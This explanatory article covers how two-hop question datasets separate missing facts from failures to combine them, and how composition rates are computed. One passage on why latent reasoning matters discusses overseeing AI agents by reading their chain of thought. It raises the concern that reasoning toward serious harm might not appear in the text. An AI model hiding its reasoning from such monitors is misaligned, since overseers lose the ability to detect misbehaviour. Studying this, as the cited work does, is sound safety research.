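# Separating missing knowledge from failed composition in two-hop question datasets

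## Two-hop questions and the ways an answer can be right or wrong

Answering a two-hop question takes two facts, the first of which identifies the subject of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies large language models using unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To finish this one, a reader works out that the performer is John Lennon, whom the sentence doesn't mention, and then recalls that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Language models often finish such sentences wrongly even when they have learned both facts. They also sometimes finish them correctly for reasons that have nothing to do with the intermediate answer, which here is Lennon. Researchers build datasets of two-hop questions to measure how often a model combines the two facts, and most of the work is in telling these cases apart.

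The notation is short. A fact links two entities through a relation, and Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each relation as a function:

$$r_1(e_1) = e_2, \qquad r_2(e_2) = e_3, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad r_2(r_1(e_1)) = e_3.$$

Here $e_1$ is the head entity, which is named in the question ("Imagine"). The relation $r_1$ ("performer") leads from it to the bridge entity $e_2$ (John Lennon), which is not named in the question. The relation $r_2$ ("spouse") leads from the bridge entity to the answer entity $e_3$ (Yoko Ono). A question about only one of these facts is single-hop, as in "The performer of Imagine is" or "The spouse of John Lennon is". Questions built on the same pattern, such as "mother of song's singer", share a composition type.

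Writing a relation as a function assumes that it has exactly one value for each subject, but some relations have several. Lennon married twice, so a model that answers "Cynthia Powell" gets no credit even though it has joined two true facts. Yang and colleagues try to use only facts whose object is the only one or the best known, but concede that some noise comes from Wikidata, the free online database where they got their facts.

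### Latent reasoning and chain of thought

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and computes each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. If the model has to answer immediately, it must identify Lennon within those layers before it outputs the first token of "Yoko". Answering without writing any intermediate step is called latent reasoning. In a chain of thought, the model first writes something like "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and then gives the answer. Once it has written Lennon's name, the remaining question is close to a single hop.

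Biran and colleagues traced the intermediate steps inside several open models. In the early layers, the model's internal state at the word "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon. The answer appears in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, if it encodes Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his marriage.

A model can also use both kinds of reasoning together. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that with silent hops, each written step in a chain of thought can cover two hops instead of one, so the same number of steps could in principle follow a chain of twice as many hops.

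Models have quickly become better at answering two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, and 60% when meaningless filler text followed the question. The small models trained in *Physics of Language Models* did poorly on a latent two-hop task about birth years. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most of the rest stayed near random guessing.

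### Why the silent kind matters

People who maintain a model would like to correct a fact without retraining it. If the model works out the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" from two stored facts, correcting either fact also corrects the combined answer. If the model has stored the combined answer separately, Yang and colleagues argue, editing the base facts will never be enough, because the change won't reach that answer. Whether a model combines facts or stores the combined answer also matters for where it keeps knowledge, since a fact that it joins to others on demand needs to be stored only once.

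A model that can combine facts it already knows may still fail to combine them with a new one. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used further training to teach models that a person had changed citizenship. The models gave the new country when asked for the person's citizenship, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they tended to name the old country's leader or someone who led no country.

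The other motive is safety. One way to oversee an AI agent is to read its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if the agent has to write down the reasoning that matters. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argue in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if models struggled with even two-hop questions unless they could write out the steps, that would be some evidence that the far longer reasoning behind a serious harm would also have to appear in the text. In their experiments, models failed to combine two invented facts learned in separate documents but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Greenblatt's figures further weaken the premise that models need to write out the steps, at least for short chains.

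The argument is fairly indirect, and Balesni and colleagues suggest that tests in which one model monitors another during realistic tasks would settle the matter better. They also warn that two errors can spoil any two-hop result: spurious successes, where a model gets the answer without reasoning, and spurious failures, where an artificial set-up hides an ability the model has.

### Eight outcomes

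*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single benchmark accuracy figure cannot show whether a correct answer came from memory or from reasoning. Two-hop questions partly solve this problem because each can be split into two simpler questions. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), which extends the data of Biran and colleagues to several languages, derives five queries from every chain. For one chain, these include the full question ("What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"), the first hop (Harper's country of citizenship) and the second hop (the capital of Canada).

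With the two-hop question and both single hops each marked right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes.

| First hop | Second hop | Two-hop answer | What the outcome could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | The model joined the facts, or took a shortcut, or wrote out the bridge entity first |
| right | right | wrong | The model failed to join the facts, or misread the question, or gave a valid answer that the dataset does not list |
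| right | wrong | wrong | The second fact is missing |
| wrong | right | wrong | The first fact is missing |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Both facts are missing |
| right | wrong | right | A shortcut, or a badly worded second-hop question |
| wrong | right | right | A shortcut, or a wrong bridge entity that happens to lead to the right answer |
| wrong | wrong | right | A shortcut or a lucky guess, unless the marking of the single hops is at fault |

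A shortcut is any route to the right answer that does not join the two facts. Papers sometimes define "correct" cases differently. Biran and colleagues call a case "correct" when the model gets the two-hop question and the first hop right, whether or not it gets the second hop right, so their group covers two rows of the table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, call a case "correct" only when the model gets the two-hop question and both hops right.

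### Wrong answers

The share of wrong answers that come from missing facts depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues sorted the answers of two models on MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published in 2023 for testing edits to a model's knowledge. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, got 860 two-hop questions wrong, and in 562 of them (65%) it also failed at least one single hop. Llama 3 8B got 721 wrong and failed at least one single hop in 301 of them (42%).

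The remaining errors are composition failures, in which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly but gets the two-hop question wrong. GPT-J had 298 of these and Llama 3 had 420, even though Llama 3 answered far more two-hop questions correctly (609 against 233). A model that knows more facts has more pairs of facts it can fail to combine. The raw number of composition failures is therefore a poor measure of which model is better at combining facts, so researchers use ratios instead.

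In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured how often LLaMA-2-7B made different kinds of error despite knowing both single hops, using 200 two-hop examples from MQuAKE.

- In 36% the model stopped at the bridge entity. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, it answered "France".
- In 15% it gave an answer of the right kind that was simply wrong, such as "Italy" for the nationality of the American singer of "I Feel Love".
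- In 14% the answer was close to the bridge entity but ignored what the question asked about it. For the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated, the model offered Los Angeles or New York.
- In 12% the model applied the second relation to the head entity. Giorgio Chinaglia was an Italian footballer, and when asked for the home country of Chinaglia's sport the model said "Italy" where the dataset has "England".

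The answer "France" is ambiguous on its own. The model may have found the bridge entity but failed to go further, or it may have misread the question as asking for a country. Shi found that models also answered with the bridge entity when questioned about newly taught facts, and these answers made up 25–56% of the errors under two training methods.

Misreading the question can't explain every failure, though. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained them further on one-hop and two-hop questions about some of those people. The models therefore had every chance to learn what a two-hop question asks for. On people who had appeared only in biographies, they answered 93% of single hops correctly but only 1% of two-hop questions. Zhang, Wang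 and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar failure using abstract symbols instead of language, whenever the second fact had never served as a second hop in training. These are small models trained on artificial data, so we shouldn't assume that commercial systems would also score near zero. But the results show that a model can learn both facts and the form of the question and still fail to answer it.

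Biran and colleagues took questions that ordinary pretrained models had got wrong and copied each model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, in effect giving the model more layers. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one such copy produced the right answer. That figure is an upper bound, since it allows the best choice of layers for each question, but it is consistent with the idea that the models had the facts and ran out of layers in which to combine them.

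A model can also give a wrong answer after combining two pieces of information correctly, if one of them is false. For example, a model that wrongly identifies Paul McCartney as the performer of "Imagine" might answer "Linda McCartney" when asked for the performer's spouse. Partly for this reason, Yang and colleagues did not rely on accuracy. They measured how closely a model's predictions for the two-hop prompt match its predictions for the single-hop prompt about the bridge entity, whether or not either is correct.

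### Right answers

A right answer has at least as many possible sources. The model may have joined the facts, or it may have memorised the answer as a unit. Plenty of writing about "Imagine" mentions Yoko Ono, so a model can link the song to her without going through Lennon. Such co-occurrence, the appearance of two entities in the same training text, is among the hardest things to rule out. The model may also guess a frequent answer, such as "United States", which is a decent guess for any famous singer's nationality. Or a name may reveal the answer, as when a question asks for the location of a university with "Washington" in its name. And a model told to answer directly may still write out the bridge entity, in which case the answer comes from real reasoning but not latent reasoning.

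Some borderline questions formally involve two facts but hardly require the model to combine them. Greenblatt left out questions such as "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" because "17th US president" appears so often next to the name Andrew Johnson that a model can treat it as another name for him.

When a model gets the two-hop question right but a single hop wrong, it is natural to suspect a shortcut, and Liu and colleagues define shortcuts this way. Older models showed the same pattern. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...?*, tested three systems on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. Among the two-hop questions that a system answered correctly, it failed at least one single hop in 49.8% to 60.4% of cases. The most common combination by far was a wrong first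 hop with a right second hop. For example, one system was asked what year Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a certain Arnold Schwarzenegger film. It named the wrong film but still correctly answered 1999, apparently because the band's name was near the date in the text.

Part of that result comes from strict marking. Tang and colleagues also scored the answers by a looser rule that accepts "City of Angles" for "City of Angles (film)", and by that rule the share falls to roughly 38–49%, which is still high. But a model may know a fact even when its single-hop answer is marked wrong. It may also combine its facts and reach the right answer by luck. For example, if it credits an American singer's song to another American, it will still get the singer's nationality right.

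The top row of the table is harder to interpret, because checking each hop separately can't show whether the model combined them. A model that knows who performed "Imagine" and whom Lennon married can still answer "Yoko Ono" from her association with the song alone. To distinguish composition from such shortcuts, dataset builders have to choose or filter the two-hop questions.

### Four datasets of real-world facts

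Most of the evidence on how models handle facts learned in ordinary training comes from four datasets. Compositional Celebrities, by Ofir Press and colleagues, combines a celebrity's place or date of birth with a second fact about that place or date, such as the country's calling code. TwoHopFact, by Yang and colleagues, has 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 composition types, each paired with the single-hop prompt about its bridge entity. The Hopping Too Late dataset, by Biran and colleagues, has 82,020 queries, built outward from bridge entities with many facts in Wikidata. SOCRATES is much smaller, with 7,232 cases of 17 composition types, because its makers tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by a shortcut.

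## Checking that a model knows each single fact

A wrong two-hop answer is a composition failure only if the model has both facts, so testers first need to find out which facts it has. They usually do this with a single-hop check, asking about each fact separately and counting the two-hop answer only if the model gets both right. Testers have to decide how to word the questions, how many times to ask them, which answers to accept and whether to check both hops. Each decision changes which two-hop questions stay in the sample, and so changes the estimate of how often the model composes facts.

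Passing the check shows only that a model can state a fact. The models that Karmim and colleagues trained failed to compose facts even when their single-hop accuracy reached 97%.

### Which hops to check

In SOCRATES, a two-hop question counts towards a model's score only if that model answers both single-hop questions correctly. An answer is correct if it matches the entity's name or one of its listed aliases, ignoring differences such as capital letters and punctuation.

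Biran and colleagues put a case in their "incorrect" group when the model answers both single hops correctly but gets the two-hop question wrong. For their "correct" group, the model must answer the two-hop question and the first hop correctly, but they don't check the second hop.

This choice is reasonable for Biran and colleagues, who wanted to see where in the network the bridge entity appears and so needed cases in which the model could identify it. A correct two-hop answer is some evidence that the model also has the second fact, but a model that took a shortcut may not have it. They remove some shortcuts by deleting questions that the model answers from only part of the prompt. Any that remain are in the correct group, since the incorrect group contains only wrong answers.

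In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity out of the model's internal state at the end of the first hop in 46% of both correct and incorrect cases. If the model reached some of the correct answers through shortcuts that never involved the bridge entity, those cases would lower the figure for correct cases and could hide a real difference between the two groups.

The asymmetry also makes the two groups unsuitable for computing a success rate. Suppose a model has 100 cases in each group and fails the second hop in 15 of its correct cases. Half of all the cases are correct, but the model is right on only 85 of the 185 questions (46%) that pass a check on both hops. Biran and colleagues also sampled up to 100 correct cases but only up to 50 incorrect ones for each type of bridge entity, to keep the groups about the same size. The 388 correct and 351 incorrect cases for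 LLaMA 2 7B therefore don't show how often it composes facts.

Another approach is to check the dataset once with a strong model instead of checking every model. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. This is good evidence that the questions make sense and that a strong model knows the facts, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 knew them, so GPT-4's two-hop score of 9.7% doesn't separate missing facts from failures to combine them.

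### Wording the question and repeating it

Biran and colleagues use unfinished sentences, which suit models trained only to continue text. But a continuation can be true without naming the performer, as in "The performer of Imagine is one of the most famous musicians of his time". Direct questions make such answers less likely and suit models trained to answer users. Testers should use the same format for the single hops and the two-hop question. Otherwise, a model that handles the two-hop format badly will look like one that can't compose facts.

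Evidence from other tasks suggests that wording can affect scores a great deal. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested this on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, by replacing each correct option with whichever paraphrase the model scored highest and leaving the wrong options alone. Accuracy rose by about 8% for a 1-billion-parameter model and by about 14% for models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the test's wording causes a substantial fraction of apparent errors. That is probably right, but the method exaggerates the effect. It picks the best of several wordings for the correct option and allows only one for each wrong option, so accuracy would rise somewhat even for a model that knew no science.

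*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports much larger swings. The prompts contained information that conflicted with what models had memorised, and the researchers measured how often the models answered from memory. A 14-billion-parameter model never did so with a standard question-and-answer template, but did so 95% of the time with a different one. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 2.1% to 95.2%. For the older GPT-2 models, it changed by only 7 to 16 percentage points. A single-hop check normally has no conflicting text in the prompt, so the swings there may be smaller. Still, a tester who had used only the first template could easily have concluded that the larger models had nothing memorised.

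Testers can ask about each single hop in several ways, but they then have to decide whether a model must answer every wording correctly or only one. Requiring only one gives the model more chances to pass by guessing, while requiring all of them rejects a fact the model knows if it answers one wording incorrectly.

Repeated sampling raises the same problem. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most likely next token, so it gives one fixed answer. If testers instead sample from the model's probabilities, they can ask the same question several times and get different answers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of correctly guessing a fact it doesn't know. Over five independent tries, it has a 67% chance of being right at least once and a 0.03% chance of being right every time.

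Requiring five right answers out of five does not rule out guessing, because a model's guesses are often not independent. A model that assumes every unfamiliar singer is American will give the right nationality for an American singer every time, even if testers rephrase the question.

Drawing more samples doesn't reveal every fact a model knows either. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares the facts that models encode internally with those they express in their answers. In an extreme case, a model knew an answer perfectly by the internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated samples.

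### Marking the answer

Exact matching rejects many correct answers. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) marked answers by hand for 676 HotpotQA questions and their sub-questions, partly to avoid rejecting "Nashville, Tennessee" where the reference answer was "Nashville". Marking by hand raised measured accuracy slightly.

Tang and colleagues' looser rule uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the word overlap between two answers. They accept an answer if its F1 exceeds 0.8, or if it exceeds 0.6 and one answer contains the other. In their published counts, a system called DFGN passed both single hops on 27.9% of questions under exact matching and got the two-hop answer right on 82% of those. Under the looser rule, it passed both on 40.5% and got 90% of those right. For the other two systems, the two-hop success rate on questions where they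 passed both single hops rose by only one or two points.

Looser marking lets more questions pass the single-fact check, which could lower the two-hop success rate, but it also accepts more two-hop answers, which raises that rate. The net effect is hard to predict. Testers should at least mark single-fact and two-hop questions by the same rule.

A language model can also act as the judge. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort 2,500 answers into categories such as incomplete answers, factual errors and answers in the wrong language. Unlike exact matching, a judge can make these distinctions and recognise a name that no alias list contains. But a judge also makes errors. It might accept a long answer that mentions the right person among several others, so testers need to compare a sample of its decisions with human decisions.

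### How errors in the check change the estimate

These choices can produce two kinds of error. In a false pass, the model gets a single hop right without knowing the fact. In a false fail, it knows the fact but fails the check because of how the question is worded or how the answer is marked.

In an invented example with 1,000 two-hop questions, the model always knows the second fact but knows the first in only 600 cases. It combines the two facts correctly in 300 of those 600, so its true composition rate is 50%. In the other 400 cases, it guesses the first fact correctly 80 times, so those 80 questions also pass the check. If the model gets all 80 two-hop questions wrong, the estimated rate is 300/680, or 44%, because the tester has counted 80 cases of missing knowledge as composition failures.

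The error shrinks if the model's lucky guesses also help it answer the two-hop questions. A model that assumes every unfamiliar singer is American may do so again in the two-hop question and then apply the second fact correctly. If this happened in 40 of the 80 cases, the estimate would be 340/680, which is again the correct 50%, but 40 of the successes would depend on a guess.

Wrongly rejecting known facts does little harm if it affects all known facts equally. If the check wrongly rejects 100 of the 600 known cases, and the model would have combined the facts in 50 of those, the estimate is 250/500, the same rate as 300/600. But a stricter check is more likely to reject facts that the model knows only weakly, and these may also be harder for the model to combine.

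Suppose the model knows the first fact very well in 300 of the 600 known cases and less well in the other 300. It joins the facts in 195 of the first 300 (65%) and 105 of the second 300 (35%). A tester now requires right answers to five paraphrases of each single hop. The lucky guesses all fail, while all 300 of the best-known cases pass, along with 100 of the less well-known cases. The model joins the facts in 35 of those 100.

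| Single-hop check | Questions that pass | Two-hop answers right | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| One prompt, which lets in 80 lucky guesses | 680 | 300 | 44% |
| Five paraphrases, which keep mostly the best-known facts | 400 | 230 | 57.5% |

Checking each fact with five prompts instead of one raises the estimated composition success rate from 44% to 57.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Part of the rise comes from removing lucky guesses, which is an improvement. The rest comes from removing questions that are hard for the model, which makes it look better at composition than it is. Testers can't separate these effects using the final percentage alone, so it helps to report how many questions remain after each version of the check, and to give separate success rates for facts the model gets right in every paraphrase and facts it gets right in only some.

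The choice of facts can greatly affect scores on a real dataset. When Greenblatt restricted the questions to facts that seemed better known, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The restriction also changed the mix of questions, keeping only those that ask for a chemical element or a US state and dropping those about award winners. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners. So neither change in score is due only to how well the models knew the facts.

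### Twenty chains with near-perfect single hops

Errors in the single-hop check can distort the result less if a model passes nearly every single hop. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses 20 handwritten two-hop chains about famous subjects. One goes from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar, with the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Three small open models answered the single hops and two wordings of each two-hop question, with three worked examples in the prompt.

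| Model | First hop | Second hop | Two-hop, first wording | Two-hop, second wording | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 9 |

The models answered at least 19 of 20 questions correctly for each single hop but only 11 to 14 of the two-hop questions, so missing facts can explain very few of the errors. They typically erred by answering with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set.

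The Gemma row shows why testing one wording of the two-hop question isn't enough. Gemma got 11 chains right with each wording, but not the same 11. It got 9 right with both wordings, 2 with only the first and 2 with only the second. Its success rate is 55% with each wording, 45% if a chain counts only when both answers are right, and 65% if one right answer is enough.

Larger models are sensitive to the prompt too. In a separate test, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to add two numbers it had to recall, with no worked examples in the prompt. It got 64.7% right, and 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times.

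With 20 chains, a single answer moves a score by five points, so differences between Yavuz's three models don't mean much. Some right answers may also come from shortcuts. One question asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, and a model can easily link the tower to Paris without first identifying the country as France. Another asks for the first name of the person who founded Apple with Steve Wozniak, and the answer, "Steve", is already in the question. All three models got both right, so the true rate of composition may be lower than the scores suggest.

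### Right answers from models that fail a single hop

When a model gets the two-hop question right but a single hop wrong, the cause may be a shortcut, a lucky guess or an error in the check.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, found that models often answered a multi-hop question correctly despite getting its first hop wrong. They trained UnifiedQA, which answers from memory, on single-hop and multi-hop questions from the ComplexWebQuestions dataset. It answered 85% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it got both single hops right, and 46% when it got only the second hop right. For RAG, which also received relevant passages, the figures were 88% and 75%.

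In one of their examples, the model looks to have taken a clear shortcut. It wrongly said that the Indianapolis Colts won the 2006 NFC championship, an American football title. But when asked where the winners of that championship play, it correctly named CenturyLink Field, the Seattle Seahawks' stadium. If it had combined its own two answers, it would have named the Colts' stadium.

Another example shows a problem with the check itself. The full question asks about a leader of France, and the answer is Nicolas Sarkozy. The reference answer to the first hop lists both Sarkozy and François Hollande. The model named only Sarkozy, so it failed the check, although Sarkozy was the only name it needed for the full question.

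This second problem probably inflates the 46% figure. Only one of the four question types in ComplexWebQuestions links two facts through a bridge entity. The other three ask the model to narrow down a list, so their first hop often requires a complete list of names. Over all four types, UnifiedQA did slightly better on the full questions (33.3%) than on the first hops (32.9%), which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign of shortcuts. On the bridge questions alone, it correctly answered 47.5% of first hops, 38.7% of second hops and 33.4% of full questions, which is the order one would expect from a model that combines facts.

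Meng and colleagues rule out missing knowledge in their multilingual study by putting both facts in the prompt. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, receives a question and two documents, which may be in different languages. In one example, an English document identifies Shirley Temple as the actress who played a certain character, and a French document says that she served as the US chief of protocol. The researchers deleted questions that the models could answer without one of the documents.

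When the question and both documents were in English, the model failed only the first hop in 7% of the two-hop questions it answered correctly. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, that share reached 33%. The share in which it failed only the second hop never exceeded 5%.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the first document, which identifies the bridge entity, affected the answer in these cases by removing words from the documents and measuring how much the probability of the right answer changed. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and its share was usually larger when the model had failed the first hop than when it had passed everything. Adding documents on similar topics also hurt performance more than adding unrelated ones. The model was evidently using the first document even when it couldn't name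 the bridge entity when asked.

This suggests that many of these failures come from the check. The differences between languages also suggest this. With the question and both documents in Chinese, the share was 16%, more than twice the English figure, although the questions were translations of the same set. In their analysis of two-hop errors, Meng and colleagues count an answer in the wrong language as an error even if it names the right thing. If they marked the first hop the same way, a model that answered a Chinese question with "Shirley Temple" in Latin letters would fail.

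The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a model that only matched words between the question and the first document would also depend on that document, and similar documents would confuse it.

Some of the study's composition failures look doubtful as well. Meng and colleagues took cases where the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly but missed the full question. They then asked the full question again, with both single-hop questions and the model's own answers in the prompt. The second of those answers is also the answer to the full question, yet the average F1 score rose only from 7% to 40%. The remaining failures may come from the wording of the full question or from the marking.

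When the facts aren't in the prompt, a model might be able to use the hidden knowledge described in *Inside-Out* during a two-hop question even if it can't state the fact when asked about it alone. A check on both hops would discard such a success. If the check in the invented example wrongly rejected 40 of the 300 successes and none of the failures, the estimate would fall from 50% to 260/560, or 46%. Keeping every case with a failed single hop would avoid this loss but would also count successes that come from shortcuts, so testers have to read a sample of these cases to see which problem is more common in their data.

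## Formulas for how often a model composes facts

After the single-hop check, a tester knows which questions a model has both facts for, and which of those it also gets right in their two-hop form. The tester then has to choose a formula to turn these counts into a rate. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 two-hop questions, knows both facts for 600 of them and gets 180 of those 600 right. Its compositionality gap is 70% if the tester divides the 420 failures by the 600 questions, or 42% if the tester divides them by all 1,000.

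In these formulas, $N$ is the number of two-hop questions in the dataset. $K$ is the set of questions for which the model answers both single hops correctly, and $C$ is the set of two-hop questions it answers correctly. Vertical bars count the members of a set, $\cap$ means "in both" and $\setminus$ means "but not in". In the example, $N = 1000$, $|K| = 600$ and $|K \cap C| = 180$.

### Raw accuracy

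Raw two-hop accuracy ignores the single-hop check:

$$\text{raw accuracy} = \frac{|C|}{N}$$

The model may also get some of the other 400 questions right through shortcuts or luck. If it gets 40 of them right, its raw accuracy is 220/1,000, or 22%.

Raw accuracy rises when a model learns more facts, even if it gets no better at combining them. This hardly matters when a model knows nearly everything in the dataset, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. For models whose single hops nobody has checked, raw accuracy still sets an upper limit on the success rate for known questions:

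$$\frac{|K \cap C|}{|K|} \le \frac{\text{raw accuracy}}{|K|/N}$$

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of all Greenblatt's questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the questions for which it knew both facts. GPT-4 would match that rate only if it knew both facts for less than a third of the questions. It probably knew more than that, because the questions cover topics such as atomic numbers, US states and Nobel prizes. Missing facts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two models.

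### Two denominators for the compositionality gap

The compositionality gap counts composition failures, the questions in $K$ that the model gets wrong. Dividing by the known questions gives

$$\text{gap among known questions} = \frac{|K \setminus C|}{|K|} = \frac{420}{600} = 70\%$$

and dividing by all questions gives

$$\text{gap among all questions} = \frac{|K \setminus C|}{N} = \frac{420}{1000} = 42\%.$$

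Papers use the name "compositionality gap" both for a share of all questions and for a share of the questions whose component facts the model knows. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the gap in tests of the GPT-3 models, and later papers describe it differently. Balesni and colleagues call it the fraction of two-hop questions for which a model knows the facts but fails to combine them, which, read literally, is a fraction of all questions. Zhang and colleagues describe the same kind of failure but give no denominator. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) define the gap as a proportion of examples, without limiting these to examples where the model knows the facts, but the percentages they report are shares of the examples for which a model gets every hop right.

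Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, describe the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. This is a different quantity. If single-hop accuracy means the share of questions with both hops right, the drop is

$$\frac{|K|}{N} - \frac{|C|}{N} = \frac{|K \setminus C|}{N} - \frac{|C \setminus K|}{N}.$$

The last term is the share of questions the model answers correctly without passing the single-hop check. The example has 40 such questions, so the drop is 60% − 22% = 38%, and each additional lucky guess on an unknown question makes the drop smaller. If single-hop accuracy instead means the average score on individual facts, the drop will usually be larger, because a model can know one fact of a pair without the other.

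The gap among known questions is the better measure of composition. Suppose the example model learned enough facts to know both hops of 900 questions and still failed on 70% of them. Its gap among known questions would stay at 70%, but its gap among all questions would rise from 42% to 63%, even though it had become no worse at joining facts. The gap among all questions is still useful because it shows how much raw accuracy would rise if the model joined every pair of facts it knew.

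The denominators are nearly equal when a model answers almost all single-hop questions correctly. With the first wording in Yavuz's test, Qwen3-1.7B has a gap of 8/20, or 40%, using either denominator. Karmim and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by asking explicitly what fraction of two-hop predictions is correct among cases where the model answers both single hops correctly.

### Removing answers the model could have guessed

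That fraction is one minus the gap among known questions, so in the example it is 180/600, or 30%. It would be a fair estimate of latent composability if the model reached every right answer by combining the facts.

To allow for guesses, let $G$ be the set of questions that the model can still answer correctly when part of the question is missing. SOCRATES removes a question in $G$ only if the model also got the full two-hop question right:

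$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{|(K \cap C) \setminus G|}{|K| - |K \cap C \cap G|}$$

If 60 of the 180 right answers are guessable, the result is 120/540, or 22%.

Some of the questions that the model got wrong may be guessable too. A model might answer "United States" when asked for the nationality of the singer of an unnamed song, which happens to be right, and then answer "Canada" when the question names the song. Suppose there are 30 such questions. The SOCRATES rule keeps them in the denominator. A tester could instead remove every guessable question, whatever the model answered:

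$$\frac{|(K \cap C) \setminus G|}{|K \setminus G|} = \frac{120}{510} = 24\%$$

The filter Balesni and colleagues describe excludes any question that a model answers correctly when the head entity or the first relation is missing, regardless of how the model answers the full question.

The SOCRATES rule can only match or underestimate how often a model composes facts on questions it can't guess, because it keeps extra failures but no extra successes. The size of this bias varies between models. A second model with 120 right answers out of 510 unguessable questions, and no wrong answers on guessable ones, would score 24% under the same rule and look slightly better than the first.

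There is a reasonable argument for counting wrong answers to guessable questions, as the SOCRATES rule does. A wrong answer can't be a lucky guess, so it doesn't inflate the score, and the model did fail to join two facts that it knew. But the rule deletes correct answers to guessable questions, so these questions count only when the model fails on them. The filter also doesn't show that the model actually guessed, so some of the 60 deleted answers may come from real composition.

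If all 60 answers were guesses, and the filter caught every shortcut, the model composed facts on 120 of the 600 known questions, or 20%. If none were guesses, it did so on 180, or 30%. Both the 22% and the 24% fall within this range. Readers can calculate any of these figures if the tester publishes how many guessable questions the model answered correctly and how many it answered incorrectly.

### Comparing models on the same questions

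Models know different facts, so a rate among questions whose two facts a model knows covers different questions for each model. Ranking models by this rate can put them in the wrong order. For example, we can compare the example model, A, with a weaker model, B, which knows both facts for only 300 questions, all of which A knows too. We ignore guessing to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
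|---|---|---|
| 300 that both models know | 150 right (50%) | 120 right (40%) |
| 300 that only A knows | 30 right (10%) | not counted |
| Each model's own rate | 180/600 (30%) | 120/300 (40%) |

B has the higher rate when each model is scored on the questions whose facts it knows, but A does better on the questions whose facts both models know. A's rate is lower because it also includes 300 harder questions, which B's rate excludes because B doesn't know the facts. Real datasets could easily produce this pattern, since a weaker model tends to know mainly famous facts, which may be easier to combine.

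Comparative latent composability solves this problem by scoring every model on one shared set of questions. For each model $m$, let $V_m$ be the questions that survive its own single-hop check and guessing filter. The shared set and each model's score are then

$$S = \bigcap_m V_m, \qquad \text{comparative latent composability of } m = \frac{|S \cap C_m|}{|S|}.$$

In their tests on real-world facts, Balesni and colleagues draw 1,500 questions at random for each model and report results only for those whose single hops that model answers correctly, so the models are scored on different questions. This works well for their main comparison, between one model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought. It gives weaker support to their tentative suggestion that this gap may shrink in larger models, because the questions kept for a larger model probably include more obscure ones.

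Matching models by how much they know doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yu and colleagues compare models that answer between 87.7% and 89.9% of single-fact prompts consistently and correctly. Their test has 390 questions about dates and events. A question counts only if the model answers every paraphrase about each fact correctly and passes a separate check on each sub-question. The failure rate among the questions that count is a gap with a strict version of $K$ as its denominator.

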